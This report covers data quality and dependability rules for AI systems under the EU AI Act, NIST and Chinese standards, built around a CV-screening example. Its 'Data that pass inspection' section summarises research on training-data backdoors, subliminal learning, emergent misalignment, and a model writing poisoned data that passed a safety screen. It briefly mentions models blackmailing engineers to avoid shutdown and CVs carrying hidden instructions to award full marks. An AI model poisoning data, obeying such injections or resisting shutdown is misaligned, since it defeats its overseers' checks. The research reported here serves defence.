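The permission now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Legislators reasoned that bias can arise from a deployer's actions, and in systems outside the high-risk category. These additional organisations may use the permission only for bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not oblige them to look for such bias, but Article 10(2) does oblige providers of high-risk systems to look for it. According to the preamble, those providers should be able to use the permission while they prepare to meet that duty.

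So the employer in the running example may now test the screening tool on its own applicants' ethnicity data. The fourth condition appears to stop it from passing those data to the small firm, although the employer could presumably report error rates for each group, which identify nobody. The condition also constrains the firm, which sends the CVs to the model's developer and so would have to keep the ethnicity records on its own systems and match them to the scores afterwards.

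### The draft standard on data sets

The European standard prEN 18284 should make Article 10 concrete. Work on it began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes its scope as requirements and guidance for creating and managing data sets, with metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. In June 2025 Davenport, who convenes the working group, presented an outline with chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use. The chapter on use included the independence of testing data, because a model gets misleadingly high scores when tested on examples too similar to its training data. Methods for removing bias were to come from a separate standard, prEN 18283, which is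 also unfinished.

The drafters left out the permission to use sensitive data. Davenport gave two reasons. The permission is conditional and requires nothing of providers, and the committee lacked both earlier work to build on and expertise of its own, particularly on how to standardise "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary". Both phrases remain in Article 4a, which now applies to many more organisations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* had already warned about the earlier version that leaving the necessity test to providers invites inconsistent application, while a wrong guess can bring severe fines. A cautious small firm might well decide not to look for ethnic bias beyond what the law requires.

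### What NIST and the OECD ask

NIST's suggestions on data are in some ways more practical than the Act's text. NIST's *Measure*, part of a companion playbook, suggests that organisations set thresholds and alerts for how representative a data set is in its context of use, compare the intended population with the actual one, and report results separately by characteristics such as age, race and region. According to the playbook, collecting data on the full range of conditions of use is often difficult and sometimes impossible. Organisations choose their own thresholds under the playbook, whereas China sets numerical limits for some training data.

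The OECD principles are less demanding. Their accountability principle calls for data sets to be traceable, so that people can later analyse how a system reached an output. Traceability would help an investigator discover that a test set contained few older applicants, but the principles don't specify how many it should contain.

### Two thousand test applicants

Suppose the screening firm tests its tool on 2,000 past applicants. Experienced recruiters have labelled each one suitable or unsuitable for the job, and a second panel checks the labels and finds 98% of them correct. Every required field is filled in. Forty of the applicants (2%) are over 55, compared with 12% of the people who apply to the firm's customers.

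The data do well on errors and completeness but fail on representativeness, because older applicants make up 2% of the data, one-sixth of their real share. No official threshold makes this a breach, but the data would be hard to defend as "sufficiently representative" in a tool for general recruitment. If the firm sold the tool only for graduate trainee schemes, 2% might be about right.

A single summary score could hide the failure. With two groups, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, so the score is 0.90. With no older applicants at all, it would still be 0.88. Overall label accuracy can hide a similar problem. A 2% error rate across 2,000 labels means 40 wrong labels, which in the worst case could be those of all 40 older applicants.

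Having only 40 older applicants also limits what the firm can learn about errors. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) links the choice of test set to the estimation of uncertainty, because both depend on a sample that represents the people the model is used on. Suppose the tool's decision is wrong for 4 of the 40 older applicants and 196 of the other 1,960, an observed error rate of 10% in both groups. The table gives 95% confidence intervals by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, assuming the applicants are a random sample of their group.

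| Group tested | Errors | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and under | 196 of 1,960 | 10% | 8.7% to 11.4% |
| Over 55 | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4.0% to 23.1% |
| Over 55, if the test set had their real share | 24 of 240 | 10% | 6.8% to 14.4% |

The tool's error rate could be more than twice as high for older applicants as for younger ones, and this test would not detect it. Even if the tool had made no errors on the 40 older applicants, the confidence interval for its error rate would reach almost 9%.

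Matching the population's make-up helps, but the number of people tested from each group matters as well as their share. To estimate the error rate for older applicants to within about three percentage points, the firm would need roughly 385 of them. It could add a second test set of 345 older applicants, since Article 10 allows a combination of data sets. Older people would then make up 16% of the total, more than their real share, so the firm would have to weight the groups when calculating the tool's overall error rate.

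## Data quality in language models: practice and evidence

People can judge whether data are fit for a purpose only if they know the purpose. The developer of a general-purpose language model gathers text and trains the model before anyone has settled what it is for. Months later, one customer may use the model to screen job applications and another to summarise court judgments.

### Quality without a fixed purpose

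Most of the usual data quality traits are hard to apply to language model training data. Representativeness compares the data with a target population, but customers may use the model on almost anyone. Completeness depends on a list of required fields, and nobody can write one for the web. Accuracy depends on how the model is used. A page of false medical advice is an error if the model repeats it, but a model that helps moderators recognise such advice needs examples of it in its training data. CVs full of spelling mistakes are poor examples of written English but useful for training a model to screen job applications.

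The amount of text also makes its quality hard to check. Leading developers train on trillions of words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion. Developers therefore inspect samples and use software to check the rest. They also judge data by training small models on different mixtures of text and comparing the models' scores on standard tests. If those tests measure a model's abilities poorly, developers may choose worse training data.

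### What developers do to the data

Developers process the text in several ways before and during training. Each step improves some traits and can damage others.

| Step | What developers do | Trait it mainly serves | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Remove spam, illegal material and text that software rates as poor | Accuracy and relevance | Loses informal writing and dialects |
| Deduplication | Remove repeated and near-identical documents | Balance | Loses some legitimate repetition |
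| Mixing sources | Set the shares of web pages, books, computer code and each language | Representativeness and diversity | More of one source means less of another |
| Synthetic data | Use a model to write extra examples | Completeness, where real examples are scarce | Passes on the first model's errors |
| Human ratings | Pay people to write answers or choose between them | Relevance to users' requests | Builds in the raters' opinions |

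If a developer's training-data filter favours text that resembles published prose, it will tend to discard writing by people with little schooling or people using a second language. The screening tool's model may then interpret CVs from such applicants less accurately, and its average test scores may not show this.

Synthetic data carry the risk of model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output gradually lose variety and accuracy.

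Human ratings allow data quality to be judged against a purpose again. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer they prefer. The developer's instructions to raters therefore set the standard for good data. Those instructions usually describe a helpful general assistant, which is a different purpose from judging engineers' CVs fairly.

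### The EU's summary of training content

The AI Act's data rules for high-risk systems apply to the screening firm, not to the developer of the model it rents. The developer must instead publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe a six-page form in three parts:

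- general information about the developer, the model and the kinds of data;
- a list of sources, including public and private data sets, text scraped from the web, users' data and synthetic data;
- data processing, including limits on text and data mining and the removal of illegal content.

The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it mainly describes where the data came from and gives much less information about data quality.

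The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries, starting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none from these companies. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. The researchers found four summaries from smaller organisations and added a similar document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model but had not presented as a summary under the Act. One researcher scored each document against 242 criteria, and a second checked the scores. In the framework, "transparency" covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" covers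 how easily readers can find and understand the information.

| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

These scores rate the documents, not the data. The template requires little disclosure about licensed material, and Bria AI trained its model only on such material, so a short document could score well. The search also took place before enforcement began, so it cannot show how the large developers have behaved since August 2026.

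Two of the summaries cover only the later training, a gap that matters to anyone who builds on another company's model. SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a Mistral model, and Hugging Face made SmolLM3 by modifying an earlier one. The researchers found no summary for either base model, so readers could not learn about the earlier training.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published two weeks before the template, is voluntary. Blankvoort and colleagues consider its transparency chapter the relevant one for these summaries, and note that xAI signed only the security chapter. Developers that sign none of the chapters are still legally required to produce the summary.

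### NIST's actions and China's thresholds

NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), deals with data quality more directly than the EU template. NIST suggests that organisations document where their training data came from and how they curated it, set a minimum quality level, and review accuracy, representativeness, relevance and suitability at different stages of development. It also suggests that they check for duplicates, particularly among synthetic examples, and work out what proportion of the training data is synthetic, to reduce the risk of model collapse. The profile sets no numerical limits.

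The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical criteria for data quality. It is a recommended standard, but it supports the registration of services that could shape public opinion. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

| What the developer or assessor checks | Random sample | Pass mark |
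|---|---|---|
| Each source, before collection | No fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Each source, after collection | No fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each data type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered data, by software | At least 10% of each data type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Data the developer collected itself | At least 1,000 items, then 100 more | Collection records for all 1,000; none of the 100 taken against an express refusal |
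| Personal information | At least 4,000 items from all training data | Consent or another legal ground wherever an item contains any |

A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open data set. The data types are text, images, audio and video. The two 5% limits are in the standard's main text, and the other figures are from an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference".

The standard also requires developers to use several sources for each language and data type. No one may both label and review data in the same task. If a spot check finds inaccurate labels in a batch meant to teach the model a task, the developer must have the batch relabelled.

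The percentages measure acceptability more than quality. "Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to 29 risks, including inciting subversion of the state, age discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. False and harmful information is on the list, but ordinary inaccuracy is in a separate category. A corpus could pass every check in the table and contain almost nothing written by or about older workers.

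The sampling is sound for common faults. If 96% of 4,000 sampled items pass, the true share is very likely between 95.3% and 96.6%, however large the corpus. However, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that its stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

### What the screening firm can find out

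The small firm can start with the model's public summary, if there is one. The firm might learn that the developer scraped the web and used customers' data, but probably not how many CVs were in the training data or which countries they came from. The AI Act also requires the developer to give businesses that build on its model some technical documentation, including the type and origin of the training data and how it was curated.

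From 2 December 2027 the firm can also rely on the written agreement with the developer that Article 25(4), as amended, requires. That paragraph does not mention training data, so how much the firm can demand may depend on how authorities read Article 10. If Article 10 covers only testing data for a firm that trains nothing itself, the developer has a good argument for withholding its pretraining data.

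Paragraph 2 covers the different case where a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank job applicants, and so becomes the provider. The original provider must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Paragraph 4 has no such exemption, though a developer that does not want the obligations could still refuse to supply makers of hiring tools.

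The firm would probably gain more from a list of known failures than from a list of websites. It could ask which languages the developer has tested, when the training data end, and whether the developer trains on customers' inputs. NIST suggests a contract clause that lets the customer evaluate the supplier's processes. It also suggests re-evaluating any third-party model that an organisation has fine-tuned.

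### Data that pass inspection

These frameworks rely heavily on the idea that people can judge data by examining the data or its records. Several experiments published since 2025 provide evidence against this idea.

Data poisoning means planting documents in a model's training data to change its behaviour. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents a backdoor requires. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to try to make the models produce gibberish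 after a trigger phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. These results suggest that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

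Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. The study is limited because the researchers assumed that an attacker could already get documents into the data, and because 13 billion parameters is small for a current model.

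Percentage thresholds offer little protection against only 250 documents. In a corpus like the largest model's, a random sample of 4,000 documents would have less than a 1% chance of containing any of them. A software check of 10% of the data would cover about 25, but would catch them only if the software recognised gibberish as a fault, though a person reading one would notice it at once.

Reading the training documents would not reveal subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They prompted a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it generated unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a "student" model on that material. The student sometimes acquired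 the obsession even though the numbers did not mention cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small open model from the Qwen family, and other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

The effect may be narrower than it first appeared. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when teacher and student came from different base models. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. That would be only partly reassuring, because LoRA's low cost makes it attractive to small firms. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open models, and customers of the service cannot tell whether the explanation applies to them.

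Reviewers who find a fault in training data may not foresee its effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure computer code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it under several other conditions, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A programmer checking Betley and colleagues' data would have found the insecure code, but would probably have expected the model only to write more of it.

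In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso and colleagues instructed the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026). Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. A screen that works well against accidental faults may therefore fail against someone who can keep trying.

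Inspection is still the right way to find personal data, missing languages, duplicates and wrong labels, but it cannot establish that a data set is safe to train on. To establish that, developers also need to know who or what produced the data. The EU template has fields for the models that generated synthetic data, and these fields are more important than they appear because of subliminal learning. Hugging Face left one of them out of its SmolLM3 summary and put its contents under the next field.

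Developers also need to test the model itself. The Standardization Administration of China requires regular checks for backdoors, and NIST suggests testing resistance to poisoning. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family whose conduct Anthropic tested during training. The assessment found several problems, including a tendency to take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In related research, models across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Such tests can reveal faults that nobody saw in the data, but they can easily miss a backdoor if they do not include its trigger phrase.

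### Errors in the test data

NIST warns that widely used test sets can contain label errors. It cites a 2021 study in which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets.

An error rate of that size can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose recruiters have mislabelled 2% of the screening firm's test applicants. A tool that judged every applicant correctly would score 98%, while one that reproduced all the recruiters' mistakes would score 100%. If the firm chose whichever of two versions of the rented model scored one percentage point higher, it might pick the worse one.

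Contamination occurs when test material also appears in a model's training data, so the model can score well by recalling answers. It is hard to avoid when researchers publish their tests on the web and developers use web data for training. NIST suggests that organisations document any actual or possible contamination when they use benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The screening firm has an advantage because its recruiters' labels have never been public. It would lose that advantage if it sent the labels to the developer and the developer trained on them, so the contract should prohibit the developer from training on customers' inputs.

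A test with correct labels and no contamination can still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how benchmarks defined the ability in question, chose tasks and scored answers, and these weaknesses undermined the conclusions people drew from the results. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

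The screening firm's test has a similar weakness. Its labels record whether experienced recruiters thought an applicant suitable, so a high score shows that the tool's ratings match recruiters' opinions, including any prejudices they share. Job performance would be a better measure of suitability, but the firm could obtain it only for applicants whom employers hired.

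## What dependability means and how it is measured

The screening firm can use a test set with accurate labels to measure how often its tool is right on the day of the test. Employers and applicants also need the tool to work next month, on unusual CVs, and while the model's developer is having technical problems. Engineers call this wider property dependability, and they were defining and measuring it decades before language models existed.

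### Five attributes and a chain of causes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability in two ways. The original definition is the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. The alternative is the ability to avoid failures that are unacceptably frequent or severe. Every system fails sometimes, so the second definition is easier to apply, but someone must first decide what is acceptable.

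Dependability has five attributes:

- availability: the system is ready to deliver correct service;
- reliability: correct service continues without interruption;
- safety: there are no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment;
- integrity: nobody and nothing alters the system improperly;
- maintainability: people can repair and modify it.

The same paper separates faults, errors and failures. A fault, such as a mistake in a program, is the cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong. A failure occurs when users no longer receive correct service.

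In the two-column CV example, the fault is in the text extraction software. It lies dormant while applicants send single-column CVs. A two-column CV activates it, and the jumbled text is the error. The failure occurs when a recruiter sees an undeservedly low score. If the fault jumbles only a list of hobbies, the score may still be right, in which case the error never becomes a failure. A failure in one system can be a fault in the next. Here, the low score enters the employer's hiring process, which fails if a qualified person gets no interview.

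Engineers can break this chain by preventing faults, removing them, or designing the system to tolerate them, and they can estimate how many remain. Faults are difficult to remove from language models. When the rented model misjudges a clearly written CV, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The taxonomy's definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error covers such cases, but the firm cannot repair a cause that it can only guess at, so it has to rely more on tolerance and estimation.

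Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish solid faults, which people can reliably reproduce, from elusive ones, which they cannot. The column fault is solid because it jumbles a given CV every time. A language model's errors can be elusive because its output is usually partly random, so it may score a CV wrongly once and correctly a minute later.

### Accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience and security

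NIST takes its definitions of the first three terms from the ISO/IEC vocabulary and adapts its account of resilience from the same source.

- Accuracy is how close results come to the true values, or to values that people accept as true.
- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up performance in a variety of circumstances.
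- Resilience is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event.
- Security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access and use.

The phrase "under given conditions" matters commercially. If the firm's instructions said that the tool accepts only single-column CVs, the column fault would no longer count against the tool's reliability. It would still count against its robustness, and it would still affect applicants who had never seen the instructions.

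NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. For instance, if the firm tuned its instructions to the model until the scores closely matched recruiters' opinions of last year's applicants, the tool might handle unfamiliar careers worse.

Sources classify robustness differently. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as dependability in the face of external faults. ISO/IEC (2024), in a specification on evaluating AI systems, lists it under reliability, together with maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability. A supplier's claim that its product is robust therefore means little unless the supplier lists the conditions under which it tested the product.

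Security overlaps with dependability because both include integrity and availability. The difference is often whether the cause of a failure is deliberate or accidental. An applicant might attack a CV-scoring tool by hiding white text in a CV that instructs the model to award full marks. A word processor might also leave hidden text in a CV by accident, and the score could be just as wrong.

### What Article 15 requires

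Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended Act, gives the full text of Article 15. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article sets no level for hiring or any other use, but the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

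For robustness, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, providers must also deal with feedback loops. For example, if the firm kept fine-tuning its model on the candidates recruiters chose from the tool's ranking, each round would reinforce the preferences learned in the previous one.

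For cybersecurity, systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. The small firm will need the developer's help, under their written agreement, to protect the rented model.

Providers choose their own accuracy metrics and must declare them, along with the results, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover the system's expected robustness and cybersecurity, any known circumstances that could affect them, and the maintenance the system needs. Article 15 does not mention repeatability, so the firm might declare 90% agreement with recruiters without checking whether the same CV gets the same score twice. The duty to perform consistently arguably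 requires that check, but the firm would be the first to interpret that duty.

### The draft standards and ISO/IEC 25059

A joint European draft on accuracy and robustness was meant to provide these details. In December 2025, ETUC expected it to reach public enquiry on 11 February 2026, but the two subjects now have separate projects. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both part 4, on accuracy (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and part 5, on robustness, sixteen months before the screening firm's duties begin. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy part will contain requirements and guidance for all sectors, so it may not specify how accurate a hiring system must be.

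DIN's catalogue entry for part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but the abstract describes a standard on transparency, so a small firm could easily order the wrong draft.

The cybersecurity standard is further ahead. The Commission reviewed a working draft in late 2025 and asked for improvements. The drafters then began a thorough rewrite, and CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) went out for enquiry in May.

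ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, adapts ISO/IEC 25010, a general quality model for software, to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2023) lists robustness, transparency and user controllability among the standard's topics. According to the standard, as quoted in arc42's *ISO 25059*, AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". Evaluators therefore have to measure how often a system is wrong and under what conditions. A second edition is in draft, according to ISO.

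None of these frameworks covers dependability in quite the way the engineers do.

| Attribute | AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 25059 and related standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | No target; Article 15 mentions backup plans | Only as part of security | Under reliability |
| Reliability | Consistent performance, Article 15 | Named | Named |
| Safety | Fail-safe plans in Article 15; risk management in Article 9 | Named | Partly, as societal and ethical risk mitigation |
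| Integrity | Resistance to outside interference, Article 15 | Only as part of security | Under security |
| Maintainability | Instructions must describe maintenance, Article 13 | Not a separate characteristic | In ISO/IEC 25010 |

The gap on availability can matter even for a hiring tool, though recruiters can read CVs themselves for a day. If the rented model stops responding halfway through a batch and the firm's software records each missing answer as a score of zero, the outage produces wrong assessments that recruiters could not detect from the ranked list.

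### Availability and uninterrupted service

The standard formula for availability uses the average running time between failures and the average time needed to restore service:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean repair time)

A service that runs for 500 hours between failures and takes 5 hours to repair has an availability of 500 ÷ 505, or 99%. So does one that fails every 50 hours and takes half an hour to repair. Their reliability is very different. If failures strike at random at a constant average rate, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is:

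reliability over *t* hours = e^(−*t* ÷ mean time between failures)

This gives 98% for the first service and 85% for the second over an eight-hour working day. An employer who uploads CVs in one long batch should prefer the first, but one who uploads a few at a time might prefer the second because its interruptions are short.

The screening tool works only when both the firm's servers and the rented model are working. If each is available 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, the tool is available about 99% of the time. The firm could rent a second model as a backup, but that model might score the same CVs differently, so an applicant's result could depend on which model was running.

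High dependability targets can be expensive. Avižienis and colleagues cite AAS, a US air traffic control project whose specification at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, which lowered the required availability from about 99.99999% to 99.999%.

Engineers define availability as readiness to deliver correct service, so a tool that promptly returns nonsense is unavailable. Suppliers, however, often count a service as available whenever it responds.

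### Succeeding on every attempt

A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts may still be unlikely to succeed eight times running. If *p* is the chance of success on a particular task and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of succeeding on all *k* attempts = average of *p*^*k* over the tasks

The averaging has to come last, because systems with the same average can behave very differently. If *p* is 0.9 on every task, the chance of eight successes is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If *p* is 1 on half the tasks and 0.8 on the other half, the chance is ½ × (1 + 0.8⁸), or 58%. The table adds a third system that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. The last column gives the success rate for a yes-or-no decision when the system makes three attempts and takes the majority answer.

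| Chance of success on each task | Average | All of 8 attempts | Majority of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every task | 90% | 43% | 97% |
| 1 on half, 0.8 on half | 90% | 58% | 95% |
| 1 on nine-tenths, 0 on one-tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

This kind of redundancy helps most against random mistakes and does nothing about solid faults. A firm that plans to meet Article 15 by running the model three times should first find out whether the model's errors are random or solid.

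A high score for repeated success can also hide a serious harm. Suppose someone applies for similar jobs at eight employers that all use the same tool. If the tool is wrong one time in ten, at random, the chance that it misjudges this person all eight times is one in 100 million. With the third system, which always misjudges the same people, one applicant in ten is misjudged by every employer.

Testers do not know *p* and must estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* gives results that are too high on average. If the tool succeeds on nine attempts out of ten, this method puts the chance of eight successes in a row at 43%. A fairer method calculates how often eight attempts drawn at random from those ten would all be successes. The draw leaves out the single failure 20% of the time, so the estimate is 20%. Averaged over many tasks, the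 second method gives the right answer.

### Testing without failures

Suppose the firm runs *n* tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a tool that fails at rate *q* gets through *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

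95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 tests without a failure, the firm can claim a failure rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 tests if one fails.

The formula holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use and the system stays the same. Tests on thirty thousand CVs from graduates would be weak evidence of how the system handles older applicants, and the firm has to restart the count when it moves to a new version of the rented model. The formula does not cover deliberate attacks, because attackers look for inputs that make the system fail.

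Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. At five minutes per CV, expert recruiters would need 2,500 hours to label 30,000 CVs. If 2% of their labels were wrong, as in the firm's earlier test set, a test meant to detect three failures would contain 600 wrong labels. For judgements about people, the quality of the labels will usually limit what testing can show long before the number of tests does.

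### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Some industries need much lower failure rates. *Dependability foundations*, a set of University of Pisa lecture slides, cites an aviation design target of 10⁻⁹, which engineers usually apply to catastrophic failures per flight hour. By the formula above, demonstrating it would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need more than three centuries.

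Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program, and having the system vote on their outputs, doesn't avoid the problem. Three versions that each failed once in 1,000 runs would all fail together once in a billion runs if their failures were independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as proving the original claim.

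Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone who starts with no strong view of a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Anyone who concludes from a few thousand hours of testing that a system will run for a billion hours without failure must have been almost convinced of it before the test began.

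The argument matters more for AI that controls vehicles or industrial plant, and for agents whose rare mistakes could do serious harm, than for a hiring tool, which nobody requires to have a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

### Safety cases and monitoring

One reply is that testing can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. Regulators and customers have long required such cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military equipment.

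The screening firm could use the same form of argument. Suppose it wants to claim that jumbled text leads to a wrong score for at most one CV in 100,000. Testing the whole tool would take 300,000 clean trials. It could divide the claim like this:

1. The extraction software jumbles at most 1 CV in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 conversions without a fault.
2. A separate check misses at most 1 jumbled text in 100 and sends the rest to a person. The evidence is 300 deliberately jumbled texts, all of which it caught.
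3. The check works as well on the texts that the software really jumbles as on those in the test. The two rates can then be multiplied to give 1 in 100,000.

The firm now needs 3,300 trials. The reduction comes from the third claim, which has the least evidence. An unusual layout might produce text that is wrong but reads smoothly, and the check might miss it far more often than it missed the crude examples in the test. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies here too. Still, a reviewer can see from the argument exactly which assumption to challenge, which would not be possible from a single accuracy figure.

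Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other kinds of evidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar systems, could support the most extreme targets. Safety cases help more with moderate targets, but they depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway.

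The AI Act requires technical documentation demonstrating that a high-risk system complies. A provider could write this documentation as a safety case, although the Act does not require one by that name. Because the small firm assesses its own compliance, an outsider might read the argument only if an authority asked for it.

Monitoring adds evidence from real use. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A tool with many customers could process 30,000 CVs in a few weeks, far more than the firm could test beforehand. However, the first applicants would bear the risk while this evidence accumulated.

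Logs record what the tool did, but someone still has to check whether it was right. Since recruiters seldom reach the bottom of the list, the employer could have experts read a random sample of the low-ranked CVs each month. If the experts read 300 CVs and found no one who deserved an interview, the employer could conclude that the tool was wrong about fewer than 1% of the people it ranked low.

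## How dependable language models are

A language model can fail even when all the software and servers behind it are working normally. Its output may contain made-up facts, or change when the same question is repeated. Its provider may also change the service without telling customers.

### Why language models make things up

A hallucination is false content that a language model states with confidence. NIST calls it confabulation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

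Their explanation starts with pretraining. Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model that cannot tell true statements from plausible false ones will also write false ones. In simplified form, their result is:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements − (true statements ÷ false statements) − calibration error

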